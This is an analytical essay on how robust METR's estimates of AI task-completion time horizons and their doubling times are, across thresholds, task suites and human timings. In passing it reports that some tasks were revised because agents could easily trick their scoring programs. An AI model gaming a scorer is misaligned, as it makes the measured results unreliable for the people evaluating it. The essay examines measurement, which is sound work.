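If agents share a slope β, the tasks an agent passes 80% of the time are easier than those it passes half the time by ln 4/β, the same amount for every agent. The equivalent difference in minutes depends on where the tasks fall on the curve of difficulty against task length. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that β is 1 and that difficulty rises by 0.3 between 3 and 30 minutes and by 2 for each tenfold increase in length elsewhere. The difference in difficulty is then about 1.4.

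An agent with a 50% horizon of five hours has an 80% horizon of about an hour. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, the flat stretch supplies only 0.3 of the 1.4, and the 80% horizon is under two minutes. The first agent's 50% horizon is five times as long as the second's, but its 80% horizon is about 35 times as long. The 80% trend would rise quickly as it crossed the flat stretch, some time after the 50% trend had done the same.

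The numbers are invented, but there is some evidence that a bent curve gives better 80% horizons. Nguyen and Fithian score a proposed 80% horizon directly. A failure on a task shorter than the horizon adds a penalty of 0.8, and a success on a longer task adds 0.2. These penalties balance at the length where the agent's true success rate is 80%, because failures there are a quarter as common as successes and are penalized four times as much. On tasks not used for fitting, their two models had lower estimated penalties than the straight-line model under all three task weightings.

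### Tasks of equal length and unequal difficulty

In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, Moss (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "80% success on one-hour tasks." The first is that the agent passes a one-hour task of average difficulty for its length 80% of the time. Moss calls the longest task length that meets this test the typical horizon. The second is that the agent's expected success rate on a randomly drawn one-hour task is 80%. The corresponding length is the marginal horizon, which is more useful to someone who does not know in advance which tasks will be hard.

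Like Nguyen and Fithian, Moss uses an item response model in which a task can be harder or easier than average for its length. These deviations are large enough that a sizable share of tasks are as hard for AI as average tasks 22 times as long.

As a rough example, an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour and a slope of 1 has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes on tasks of average difficulty. Suppose a third of all tasks are as hard as average tasks 22 times as long, and another third are as easy as average tasks 1/22 as long. The agent's success rates on 15-minute tasks are then 99% for the easy third, 80% for the middle third and 15% for the hard third, which average 65%. The hard tasks lower the average far more than the easy ones raise it, because a success rate of 80% can rise by at most 20 points. The average reaches 80% only when tasks are as short as about 3.3 minutes. At 50% the two effects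 cancel, so the typical and marginal horizons are both one hour.

Moss estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's estimates are about 110 and 5 minutes, compared with METR's 42. Moss concluded that METR overstates 80% horizons by about an order of magnitude.

The doubling time hardly enters into this dispute. Moss's estimate is 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), close to METR's. The model has a single spread of difficulty for all tasks and no separate slope for each agent, so moving from typical to marginal horizons divides every agent's figure by the same factor. As with METR's shared slope, parallel trends are built in. The shift does delay forecasts. If growth stays exponential, Moss's model puts a typical 80% horizon of one month in February 2029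 and a marginal one in October 2030. (The post also compares exponential growth with other shapes, a separate question.)

METR's researchers disputed the claim that their 80% horizons are too long. Moss had assumed that METR computes something like the typical horizon. One METR researcher replied that its method gives something closer to the marginal horizon, because the logistic curve is fitted to all attempts on all tasks of a given length, so the spread in their difficulty already flattens the curve. Moss accepted that METR does not compute typical horizons, but doubted that a curve fitted this way gives the marginal horizon either.

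The statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and agreed that the marginal definition is the right one. But in that model, the 80% horizons of recent leading models were about twice METR's figures rather than a tenth of them. The results probably differ because the two models treat tasks with only estimated human times differently. Moss pools these tasks with the ones that baseliners were timed on, so errors in the estimates look like differences in difficulty and widen the spread. The statistician modeled the two groups separately and used only the baselined tasks to define the horizon. At that point, only about five of the 30 longest tasks had baseliner times.

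Moss found this explanation plausible, but also thought that any estimate of marginal horizons from the public data would depend heavily on prior assumptions. The order-of-magnitude correction and any precise 80% horizon are therefore both poorly supported. For Opus 4.5, estimates of the 80% horizon from reasonable models of the same runs range from a few minutes to well over an hour.

### Horizons at 99%

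Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because mistakes are damaging or hard to detect. The original paper ruled out confident measurements even at 95%. The formula places the 99% horizon 6.6/β doublings below the 50% horizon and the 80% horizon 2/β doublings below it, so an error in β changes the first gap more than three times as much as the second. For Opus 4.6, METR's separate slope gives a 99% horizon of about 19 seconds and the shared slope gives about two minutes, although the 50% horizons from the two fits differ by a factor of only 1.4.

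The alternative is to measure directly the length at which agents pass 99% of tasks. Kwa estimates that this would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. With 30 tasks in a band, an agent whose true success rate is 97% has a 40% chance of passing them all, so a perfect score would be weak evidence of 99% reliability. With 300 tasks, the same agent should fail about nine, and an agent at 99% about three. If each band covered a factor of four in length, a suite running from one second to 30 hours would need some 2,400 tasks, more than ten times as many as TH1.1 has. Running a few tasks many times is no substitute, because repeated attempts at one task usually end the same way, and a narrow set of tasks may leave out the kinds on which an agent would fail in practice.

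The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them had broken scoring programs or unfair instructions, no agent could succeed on more than 98% of them, and every model would have a 99% horizon of zero.

Agents may have a similar ceiling. Barry's factor of 0.995 was loosely based on research suggesting that people fail between one in 200 and one in 100 trivial tasks. Suppose an agent fails 2% of tasks for reasons unrelated to their length. Its 50% horizon can double many times while its 99% horizon stays at zero. If a later model cuts that rate to 0.5%, the 99% horizon jumps from zero, perhaps to several minutes, and no doubling time can be calculated for that jump. METR expects similar trends at higher thresholds, which is reasonable if agents become more reliable on easy tasks as quickly as they extend their reach to long ones. The similarity of the 50% and 80% trends is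 weak evidence for that, since both come from a curve on which success approaches 100% as tasks get shorter.

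## Does the doubling time survive a change of tasks?

Changing the tasks is a harder test of the doubling time than changing the success threshold, because it changes the passes and failures to which the curve is fitted. A new threshold only changes which point researchers read off the same curve. METR has changed its suite twice, in January and November 2026, and other studies have applied the same method to quite different kinds of work.

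### From 170 tasks to 228

For the January version, TH1.1, METR added 73 HCAST tasks to the first suite, removed 15 existing tasks and revised 53 others, usually because the instructions were confusing, the scoring program had errors or agents could easily trick it. So 126 of the 228 tasks are new or revised. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then estimated new horizons for 14 models.

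| Models included | Doubling time on TH1 | Doubling time on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (95% interval 129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row is weaker evidence of stability than it looks. METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because they would have needed a substantially different scaffold. Both columns therefore use their old horizons, which determine the early end of the fitted line. From 2023 on, where METR has measurements on both suites, the doubling time is a fifth shorter on the new suite, with 2.8 doublings per year instead of 2.2.

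The doubling time still falls by a fifth when both fits use the same models, so the slight difference between the original sets of models does not explain the change. METR lists both horizons for seven leading models, and straight lines through those seven give doubling times of about 174 days on the old suite and 138 on the new one. About three quarters of the difference comes from two versions of GPT-4. The horizon of the March 2023 version fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and that of the November 2023 version from 8.5 to 3.6. Among recent models, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 320. Progress since 2023 looks faster mainly because the leading models of 2023 have shorter horizons on the new suite.

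METR also switched its evaluation software from Vivaria, its own system, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To separate the effects of the new software and the new tasks, it ran five models on the old tasks under both systems. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6 minutes, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes, and the other three changed by less than a fifth. On the new tasks, three models had nearly the same horizons under both systems. METR therefore attributes most of the change to the tasks and to chance variation between runs.

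The new figure of 131 days lies just inside the old interval, but METR points out that this is weak reassurance. The interval allows for an entirely new draw of tasks, and because the two suites share a large part of their tasks, the result should have changed much less. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty with a slightly different trend, and calls this a natural consequence of adding tasks without rigid selection criteria. If that is right, 165 and 131 days can both be correct doubling times for their own suites.

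Such a revision is easily misread as news about AI. The online post *METR Time Horizons* concluded from TH1.1 that estimates of progress had become much faster, and compared METR's old doubling time of seven months with growth of about tenfold a year. That comparison combines the effects of a later start date and a new task suite. Starting the trend in 2023 instead of 2019 shortens the doubling time on the old suite from 196 days to 165, and switching to the new suite then shortens it to 131.

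### Running out of long tasks

The added long tasks made the horizon estimates for the best models more precise, but only briefly. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its estimated horizon with TH1 and 2.3 times with TH1.1. Opus 4.6 then had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an upper end of 66 hours. As Cotra explains, the suite has far fewer very long tasks than short and medium ones, and the times people need for them are more often guesses. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less.

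A suite becomes saturated when the best agents pass most of its hardest tasks. Suppose an agent has a slope of 0.8 and all 31 long tasks in TH1.1 take people 15 hours. The agent should pass about 16 of them if its horizon is 16 hours, and about 24 if its horizon is 64 hours. Each doubling therefore adds only about four passes, while luck in which tasks the suite contains can easily change the count by five. METR warned about figures above 16 hours for roughly this reason when it published the result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

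Saturation can cause errors in either direction. It distorts doubling times most when they are measured over short periods, because the newest models lie at the end of the trend line, where a single point affects the slope most.

### Longer and more open-ended tasks

METR responded with TH2, which Kinniment and colleagues published in November 2026. It keeps the basic method but, according to Newsroom America, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the frontier horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. This trend covers both TH1.1 and TH2.

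The later estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is somewhat shorter than the 131 days from TH1.1 alone. It uses a different set of tasks, but it also includes a year of newer models, and TH1.1 had already given 89 days for models released since 2024. Growth is therefore still exponential after the change of tasks, and the doubling time is within the range produced by earlier choices of period and suite.

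A mismatch between the two suites would distort the combined trend. A 40-hour week is longer than any task in TH1.1, so only the new tasks can support a horizon of that length. Suppose the true horizon doubles every four months for three years, or nine times, but the new tasks are a little too easy for their stated length, so the latest models' measured horizons are twice as long as they should be. The trend would then show ten doublings in three years, or one every 3.6 months. There is no evidence that this happened, but a factor of two is a small mismatch by the standards of these measurements. Running the same models on both suites, as METR did for TH1.1, would detect it.

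Kinniment and colleagues include a warning in the title of their report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The exponential finding also applies only to some capabilities. If every model fails at a kind of work, such as designing useful evaluations, METR cannot estimate a horizon or doubling time for it. If METR leaves such work out of the fit, the trend describes only tasks on which models have begun to succeed. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative evaluations but said a fuller understanding needs much more work.

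### A few tasks in the decisive range

During 2025 the frontier horizon was between one and four hours, and the first suite had 14 tasks of that length. *How to game the METR plot* argues that this is far too few to support conclusions about the pace of AI. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, passed about 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours, but its estimated 50% horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed every attempt at the six tasks of two to four hours. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests, and the author suspects that Anthropic had avoided training the model in hacking. If so, Anthropic's policy on hacking lowered the model's estimated horizon on software tasks in general.

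The same dependence could work in the other direction. Short descriptions of the HCAST tasks are public, so a developer could train a model on similar problems. Companies have commercial reasons to train on cybersecurity and machine learning anyway, and most tasks in that range are on these subjects. The author does not accuse companies of training on similar problems to look good on METR's chart.

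The more densely a suite covers the range of task lengths, the less each task changes an agent's horizon. If there are K tasks for every doubling of human time, an agent that doubles its horizon passes about K more tasks. HCAST and RE-Bench together had 104 tasks in the first suite, ranging from one minute to 30 hours. That range is nearly 11 doublings, so K is about 10, and each extra task passed lengthens the horizon by about 7%. A commenter on the post gives overall scores of 66% for o3 and 75% for Opus 4.5, a difference of about 15 tasks out of 170. Their horizons on that suite were 94 and 289 minutes, which are 1.6 doublings apart, close to the 1.5 expected from 15 tasks at about ten per doubling.

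About 15 more passes therefore tripled the horizon. The commenter says a chart of the raw scores would have looked like slow progress. One METR researcher, replying in a personal capacity, agrees that the trend is exponential because task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and the models' raw scores rise at a roughly constant rate. The researcher denies that the logistic curve is responsible, since other curves also give exponential growth. Another METR researcher, who co-wrote the original paper, ranked the small number and limited range of tasks near the top of the reasons people overrate time horizons.

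In a January 2026 METR note, Kwa argues that the rate of growth can still be estimated because the horizons, though individually imprecise, range over several orders of magnitude. This argument is convincing for the trend since 2019, because two extra passes would lengthen a horizon by only about 15%, which is trivial compared with growth of more than 3,000-fold. It is less convincing for the pace within a single year or for a comparison of two successive models.

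A few tasks can greatly change a model's horizon, even in the larger suite. About 15% of TH1.1 is public, including all five of its RE-Bench tasks. In the March 2026 METR note, Barry recalculated the horizons using only private tasks. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Training on the public tasks could explain the drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench tasks.

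The more likely explanation is that Opus 4.6 is particularly good at optimisation tasks, such as making a program run faster. It passed nearly every attempt at four such tasks in RE-Bench, on which Opus 4.5 had succeeded at most half the time, and it did well on similar tasks elsewhere. A 40% cut in the time horizon is about three quarters of a doubling, or some three months of progress at 131 days per doubling, which matters little over the whole period since the first GPT-4. Barry regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty in METR's horizons, often a factor of two in either direction, and larger than any choice of statistical method.

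### The join between short and long tasks

The first suite also combined two collections, the very short SWAA questions and the longer HCAST tasks. GPT-2's horizon comes entirely from SWAA, while GPT-4's depends mostly on the longer tasks. Growth estimates for the period before 2023 therefore compare models that METR in effect measured on different collections. If a minute of SWAA work and a minute of HCAST work are not equally hard for AI, the trend could bend where the tasks change even if the models improved steadily, and some or all of the apparent acceleration around 2024 could be due to that change.

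Kwa concedes that SWAA is of lower quality than some easy benchmarks, but argues that this hardly matters because the long-run slope is similar whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds. The average doubling time from GPT-2 to o3 is 165 days with the half-second horizon and 203 days with the three-second one. This 38-day difference is modest over six years, but it is about as large as the difference between TH1 and TH1.1.

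The same uncertainty matters much more for estimates of acceleration. The first GPT-4 has a TH1.1 horizon of 3.5 minutes. The doubling time from GPT-2 to that model is 171 days if GPT-2's horizon is half a second and 243 days if it is three seconds. Since 2023 the doubling time has been 131 days, so progress would have sped up by a factor of 1.3 in the first case and 1.9 in the second.

A second possible bend is at longer task lengths, between 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian estimated that difficulty barely rises with task length. If horizons are literal task lengths, a steady rise in ability would produce a burst of growth in this range. The frontier rose from about four minutes in 2023 to 39 minutes with o1 in December 2024, crossing most of the range just as growth seemed to speed up. METR's published horizons are less exposed to this problem because they follow the agents'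 estimated ability almost exactly.

Several checks count against a large effect of SWAA itself:

- A reader of *How to game the METR plot* refitted the line relating average success to task length without SWAA. Success fell by 7.6 percentage points per doubling of length instead of 7.2, so there was no sign of a jump in difficulty at the join. The fit was much looser, with an R² of 0.51 instead of 0.83. One of METR's researchers replied that a narrower range of lengths always lowers R², and that METR had built SWAA to widen the range.
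- Barry found that leaving out SWAA changes the horizons on TH1.1 by less than 10%.
- On the longer tasks alone, growth from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate for 2019 to 2025, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reports.

The doubling time is also shorter since 2024 than since 2023 on both suites, and neither fit includes a model from the SWAA era, so the join can't fully explain the faster growth. But it does make precise comparisons with the years before 2023 unreliable.

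### Other kinds of work

Outside METR's suite, the level of the horizon and its rate of growth behave differently. METR's researchers applied the method to existing benchmarks in their 2025 study of other domains. Kwa's note summarises the levels they found and adds a physical task.

| Kind of work | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's software tasks | About 2 hours (Claude Sonnet 4.5, on TH1) |
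| Mathematics | Fairly similar to software |
| Visual computer use, such as clicking through a website | 40 to 100 times shorter than software |
| Making coffee in the real world | About 2 minutes (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

Kwa attributes the gap in computer use partly to models misreading the screen. METR found similar exponential trends in these other domains. If computer use grows as fast as software, with a doubling time of 131 days, a 40- to 100-fold gap amounts to a delay of about two years. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so no single time horizon describes what a model can do in general.

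Doubling times vary less than levels, though by more than METR's intervals for its own suite would suggest.

| Tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Under 3 months |
| TH1.1 and TH2 together | About 3.6 months |
| TH1.1, models since 2023 | 4.3 months |
| TH1, models since 2023 | 5.4 months |
| Tasks done without written reasoning | 8 to 13 months, depending on the category |

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real faults in open-source programs, and Kwa and colleagues used it in their original paper as a check on their own suite. Its human times are engineers' estimates of how long a repair would take. If these estimates leave out the time needed to get to know a program, they understate quick repairs by a larger proportion than long ones, which makes the measured doubling time shorter. For example, growth from 5 minutes to 80 is four doublings, but adding half an hour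 to both gives growth from 35 minutes to 110, which is fewer than two. The very short doubling time may therefore be due as much to the estimates as to the models.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (June 2026) reports the slowest growth. It tests models without chain of thought (CoT), the intermediate reasoning that a model writes down before it answers. Doubling times ranged from 246 to 387 days across task categories, roughly two to three times METR's 131 days. Not all of this difference is due to the tasks, because the study also changes what the models may do. But even among its own categories, the longest doubling time is more than one and a half times the shortest.

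Developers' priorities are one likely reason for such differences. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress accelerated on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where companies have concentrated their training and where a program can check the answers. It finds no clear acceleration on a fourth, WeirdML V2, which uses a setup that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Epoch AI cautions that this benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change with confidence.

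Horizons may also be growing more slowly on companies' own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons inferred from data inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons for the same models. The METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and from June to October 2026 OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's trend. The difference in length fits the large gaps between domains, but the difference in growth is weaker evidence because it covers four months and Naam's METR-style horizons are estimates converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They also use the 80% threshold, where reasonable methods disagree most.

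### What an averaged doubling time refers to

If different kinds of task have different doubling times, a suite that mixes them has a doubling time that may belong to none. Suppose that half the tasks of every length are of a fast kind, on which an agent's horizon is h₁, and half are of a slow kind, on which it is h₂. If both success curves have the same slope, the average success rate is 50% at exactly

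t = √(h₁h₂),

the geometric mean of the two horizons. At that length, the agent is as far above 50% on one kind as it is below 50% on the other. In logarithms, the mixed horizon is halfway between the two, so its growth in doublings per year is the average of theirs. If the fast kind doubles every four months (three times a year) and the slow kind every 12 (once a year), the mixture doubles twice a year, or every six months. No task in the suite has a doubling time of six months.

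The trend also bends when the shares are unequal. The table shows agents that start with a one-hour horizon on both kinds of task, with a slope of 1 throughout.

| Share of fast tasks | Horizon after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Doubling time in the first year | Doubling time in the third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.8 hours | 6.9 hours | 15 hours | 8.2 months | 10.5 months |
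| 50% | 4 hours | 16 hours | 64 hours | 6 months | 6 months |
| 75% | 5.8 hours | 37 hours | 267 hours | 4.7 months | 4.2 months |

The agents are the same in every row, and their progress on each kind of task is perfectly steady. Yet the horizon's growth slows in the first row and speeds up in the last. As the agents' horizons on the two kinds diverge, the 50% point depends increasingly on the kind that makes up most of the suite. After three years, the horizon can be 15 hours or 267 hours depending only on the choice of tasks.

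METR chose tasks that represent skills needed in research and software engineering, but there is no census of such work to determine how many should be debugging problems and how many security contests. Kwa adds that benchmark designers mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two, which can bias the selection even when each task is fair. The use of automatic scoring narrows the selection further. A doubling time of 131 days is therefore an average over one particular set of mostly checkable software tasks. Someone who works mainly on tasks where AI time horizons grow more slowly needs the doubling time for those tasks, and testing more models or adding longer tasks of the present kinds would not provide it.

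## Does the doubling time survive a change in who is timed?

A programmer may need five minutes to fix a fault in familiar software, while an equally able newcomer needs an hour and a half. Because the time a task takes depends on who does it, METR's horizons would be different if it had timed a different group of people. Whether the doubling time would also change depends on how the ratio between the two groups' times varies with task length.

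### Maintainers and contractors

Kwa and colleagues measured such a gap on METR's own code. They took five issues (requests to fix or change something) from an internal repository and split one in two. METR's maintainers, the staff who look after that code, had recorded how long the issues took them. Contract baseliners then attempted some of the same issues, and maintainers graded the results as they would a colleague's work.

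| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing-file error in a plotting step | 5 min | 81 min | 16 |
| One half of the split issue (the contractor did a slight variant) | 5 min | 69 min | 14 |
| Simple comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 |
| Reweighting of runs in the bootstrap | 20 min | 113 min | 6 |

The researchers also ran three AI models on the issues. The models did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times. For example, no model added the comments in about 30 attempts, though a maintainer did it in five minutes. This supports METR's use of people who are new to the code. But the contractors often struggled because they didn't know the tools, while the models knew the tools but got lost in a large codebase.

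METR accepts on its measurements page that its human times are probably longer than an expert with the usual background knowledge would need.

### Errors that shift the trend and errors that tilt it

Let t be the time a task takes the people we care about, and t′ the time METR records. Suppose the two are related by

t′ = k · t^c.

If c = 1, every recorded time is wrong by the same factor k, which leaves the doubling time unaffected.

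If c is above 1, the recorded times exaggerate long tasks more than short ones. METR's odds equation becomes

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β = (h′/t′)^(β/c), where h′ = k · h^c.

The recorded times therefore fit the agents' passes and failures exactly as well as the true ones, with a different slope and a different horizon h′. No record of the agents' results can reveal c. Taking logarithms gives

log2(h′) = log2(k) + c · log2(h).

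Each time the true horizon doubles, the recorded horizon doubles c times, so a true doubling time of T is recorded as T/c. If the recorded doubling time is 4 months, the true one is 4.8 months when c = 1.2 and 3.6 months when c = 0.9.

A moderate error would be enough to produce c = 1.2. The exaggeration would have to grow by a factor of 2.4 between the first GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours.

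If METR overstates the times of long tasks by a factor of two relative to short ones, one of the recorded doublings did not happen. A factor of four would account for two. The error matters more over a shorter period, because fewer doublings are recorded in it.

| Period | Recorded doublings | True doubling time if the error grows twofold | If it grows fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to Opus 4.6 | 14.4 | 7% longer | 16% longer |
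| First GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 | 7.7 | 15% longer | 35% longer |
| One year at four months per doubling | 3 | 50% longer | Three times as long |

In the January 2026 METR note, Kwa argues that even an error that grows with task length wouldn't affect the doubling time much, because task lengths range over a factor of roughly 10,000. This is right for the trend since 2019. But Kwa also passes on a caveat from a colleague, Tom Cunningham. Most of the longer tasks have no baseliner timings, so if METR systematically overestimates or underestimates how long they take, it could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

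### An error that depends on length

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs in open-source programs, is a real example. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days on it for 2024 models, compared with 143 days on their own suite. The human times on SWE-bench are estimates for an engineer who has already spent a few hours getting to know the program. The researchers checked these estimates by timing contractors on six of the tasks.

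Four of these tasks had estimates of under 15 minutes, which the researchers had converted to a typical value of 3.9 minutes. The contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on them, with a geometric mean of 33. The other two had estimates of one to four hours, converted to 120 minutes, and the contractors averaged 132. For newcomers, the estimates were therefore about eight times too short on the quick tasks and nearly right on the long ones.

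The engineers' times rise from 3.9 minutes to 120, which is 4.9 doublings, while the contractors' times rise from 33 minutes to 132, which is two. This makes the exponent c about 2.5, so a doubling time of 70 days in the engineers' time becomes roughly 170 days in the contractors' time. Six tasks are far too few to establish c, but they show that the choice of who is timed could account for the whole difference between the two benchmarks.

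The four issues from METR's repository show the same pattern. The maintainers' time rises from 5 minutes to 20, which is two doublings, while the contractors' time rises from about 80 minutes to 113, which is half a doubling. In this range, progress measured in maintainers' time would look about four times as fast. We'd expect this pattern if newcomers need a fixed amount of time to find their way around the code. A fixed 70 minutes, plus 2.2 minutes for each minute a maintainer needs, fits these numbers. By this formula, jobs that take a maintainer 10 and 20 hours would take a contractor about 23 and 45 hours, which is almost exactly one doubling for the contractor too. The distortion would be severe for short tasks and negligible for very long ones.

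This calculation is only illustrative. The contractor's solution to the 20-minute issue still needed changes before METR could use it, so a complete solution would have taken longer. METR also designed its benchmark tasks to need little background knowledge, so the gap should be smaller on those tasks.

### Missing and failed timings

A typical task in TH1.1 has about four human attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian. But for 29% of the 228 tasks, METR either couldn't obtain human times or judged them invalid, for instance because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's value instead.

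*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* shows how fragile such values can be. No baseliner ever completed the contributor's task, so METR's main evidence for its length was the hours reported by a tester whom the contributor had hired. Both the contributor and the tester earned more if the reported hours were higher. The contributor trusts the tester but considers the incentive a bad one. METR's data also listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

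If estimates tend to be too long, and long tasks are the ones that mostly rely on estimates, c is above 1 and true progress is slower than the chart shows. Failed attempts have the opposite effect, because METR averages only the successful attempts and most attempts ended by the eight-hour mark. The contributor compares a task that takes people 1 to 10 hours with one that takes 1 to 100, with all times in each range equally likely. For both tasks, the attempts that succeed within eight hours have a geometric mean of about 4 hours. With no time limit, the geometric means would be 4.8 and 39 hours.

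Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias and expect it to be largest for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeed. They conclude that they may be underestimating the pace of progress. Survival analysis could correct for the bias by treating a failed six-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than six hours. METR chose not to do this, because many people gave up for reasons unrelated to the task.

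The contributor tested how much the estimates mattered by repeating METR's analysis with only the tasks that baseliners had completed. The result barely changed. The overall trend still reached one-month tasks before 2030, and the trend since GPT-4o still reached them before 2028. One explanation the contributor offers is that most of the estimated tasks were too hard for any model to complete. A task that every model fails has little influence on the fitted curves, whether METR lists it at 10 hours or 20. The check is less reassuring now, because recent models pass many of the longest tasks, and the lengths METR assigned to those tasks therefore directly affect the horizons, as the contributor warned at the time.

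The choice of average matters less. Kwa estimates that using the ordinary mean instead of the geometric mean would make human times about 25% longer. In the March 2026 METR note, Barry found no clear sign that timings vary more at some task lengths than at others. The increase should therefore be close to a constant factor, which would shift the trend by about a third of a doubling without changing its slope.

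A model's horizon can also be measured against how often humans fail. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* fits a curve of success rate against task length to the human baseliners' results, then finds the length at which each model's curve crosses it. The model is more reliable than the baseliners on tasks shorter than that. The crossing length doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

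The timings are the same in both calculations, and most of the difference comes from geometry. If the human curve has slope β_H and horizon H, and the model's curve has slope β and horizon h, they cross at the length t where

log t = (β log h − β_H log H)/(β − β_H).

Each doubling of h therefore multiplies the crossing point by 2^(β/(β − β_H)). If all models share one slope, the ratio of 6.8 to 1.9 implies that the human slope is about 72% of theirs. Curves with such similar slopes cross at a narrow angle, so a small shift in one moves the crossing point a long way. The human slope also depends on when METR's pay scheme made giving up worthwhile, so 1.9 months is a poor guide to the speed of AI progress.

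### Barry's correction for noise

Barry estimated how inaccurate the human times are by comparing different people's times on the same task, and METR's estimates with timings that baseliners later provided. About 80% of single timings are within a factor of 3 of a task's typical time, and about 80% of estimates are within a factor of 4. Averaging four timings per task reduces the factor of 3 to about 1.6.

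Even if these errors are random, they inflate the horizons of the best models. A task that truly takes six hours might be recorded as taking three or twelve, so the tasks with the longest recorded times will include a disproportionate number whose times are too high. An agent that passes them gets credit for longer work than it has done.

Barry's correction, which also narrowed the gap between Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons, uses a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate":

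1. Multiply the task lengths by random factors whose spread matches the estimated errors. Tasks with several timings get smaller errors than tasks with only an estimate.
2. Create 200 such datasets for each of several amounts of added noise, λ, where λ = 1 means as much again as the data already contain. Calculate the horizons for each dataset.
3. Fit the relation (horizon with added noise)/(observed horizon) = e^(gλ), where g measures how strongly noise affects the model's horizon.
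4. Set λ = −1, which stands for removing the existing noise. The corrected horizon is the observed one multiplied by e^(−g).

For Opus 4.6, this lowers the 50% horizon by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. When all agents share one slope, the horizon starts lower and falls by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes. On METR's private tasks alone, the corrected horizon with separate slopes is 5 hours 20 minutes.

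These figures are very uncertain because the method extrapolates beyond the data. Adding noise a second time left Opus 4.6's horizon unchanged in some simulations and more than doubled it in others. Barry can't rule out a true reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. A simpler check, which counts every task longer than eight hours as eight hours, lowers recent horizons by 10 to 15%.

The correction had little effect on models before Opus 4.5, so it flattens the recent end of the trend. A 36% cut in the horizon removes about 0.65 of a doubling. If the horizon seemed to double three times in a year, a cut of that size would lengthen the average doubling time from 4 months to 5.1.

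### Witkin's criticism of the sample

The strongest public criticism of the human times is Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, published in January 2026. Witkin objects that METR generalises to "humans" from about three people per task, whom it recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks. Across all of HCAST, 140 people made 563 attempts, sometimes on tasks that only loosely matched their expertise.

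Witkin considers the pay scheme especially damaging. Baseliners earned $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, so they earned more if they took longer over a task. The bonus for speed went only to the fastest person on each task, and most people could not expect to win it.

The incentive to work slowly is weaker than this suggests if people have another task to move on to. The bonus for success was half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on the task. If a task averages two hours, someone paid $80 an hour who finishes it in two hours earns $160 in wages and an $80 bonus, or $120 an hour. Taking three hours earns them $320, or about $107 an hour. Kwa and colleagues instead describe the scheme as encouraging people to give up early. Even if hourly pay made everyone 20% slower on tasks of every length, the doubling time would not change.

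Witkin anticipates this reply and argues that the errors are not a constant factor. Nobody can do very short tasks much faster, but real specialists might finish long tasks in much less time. A better sample would then narrow the range of human times and lengthen the doubling time.

This would be a large effect if it were true. If specialists were five times as fast as METR's baseliners on 12-hour tasks, but no faster on tasks of a few minutes, 2.3 of the 7.7 doublings between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 would disappear. The doubling time would rise from 131 days to about 187.

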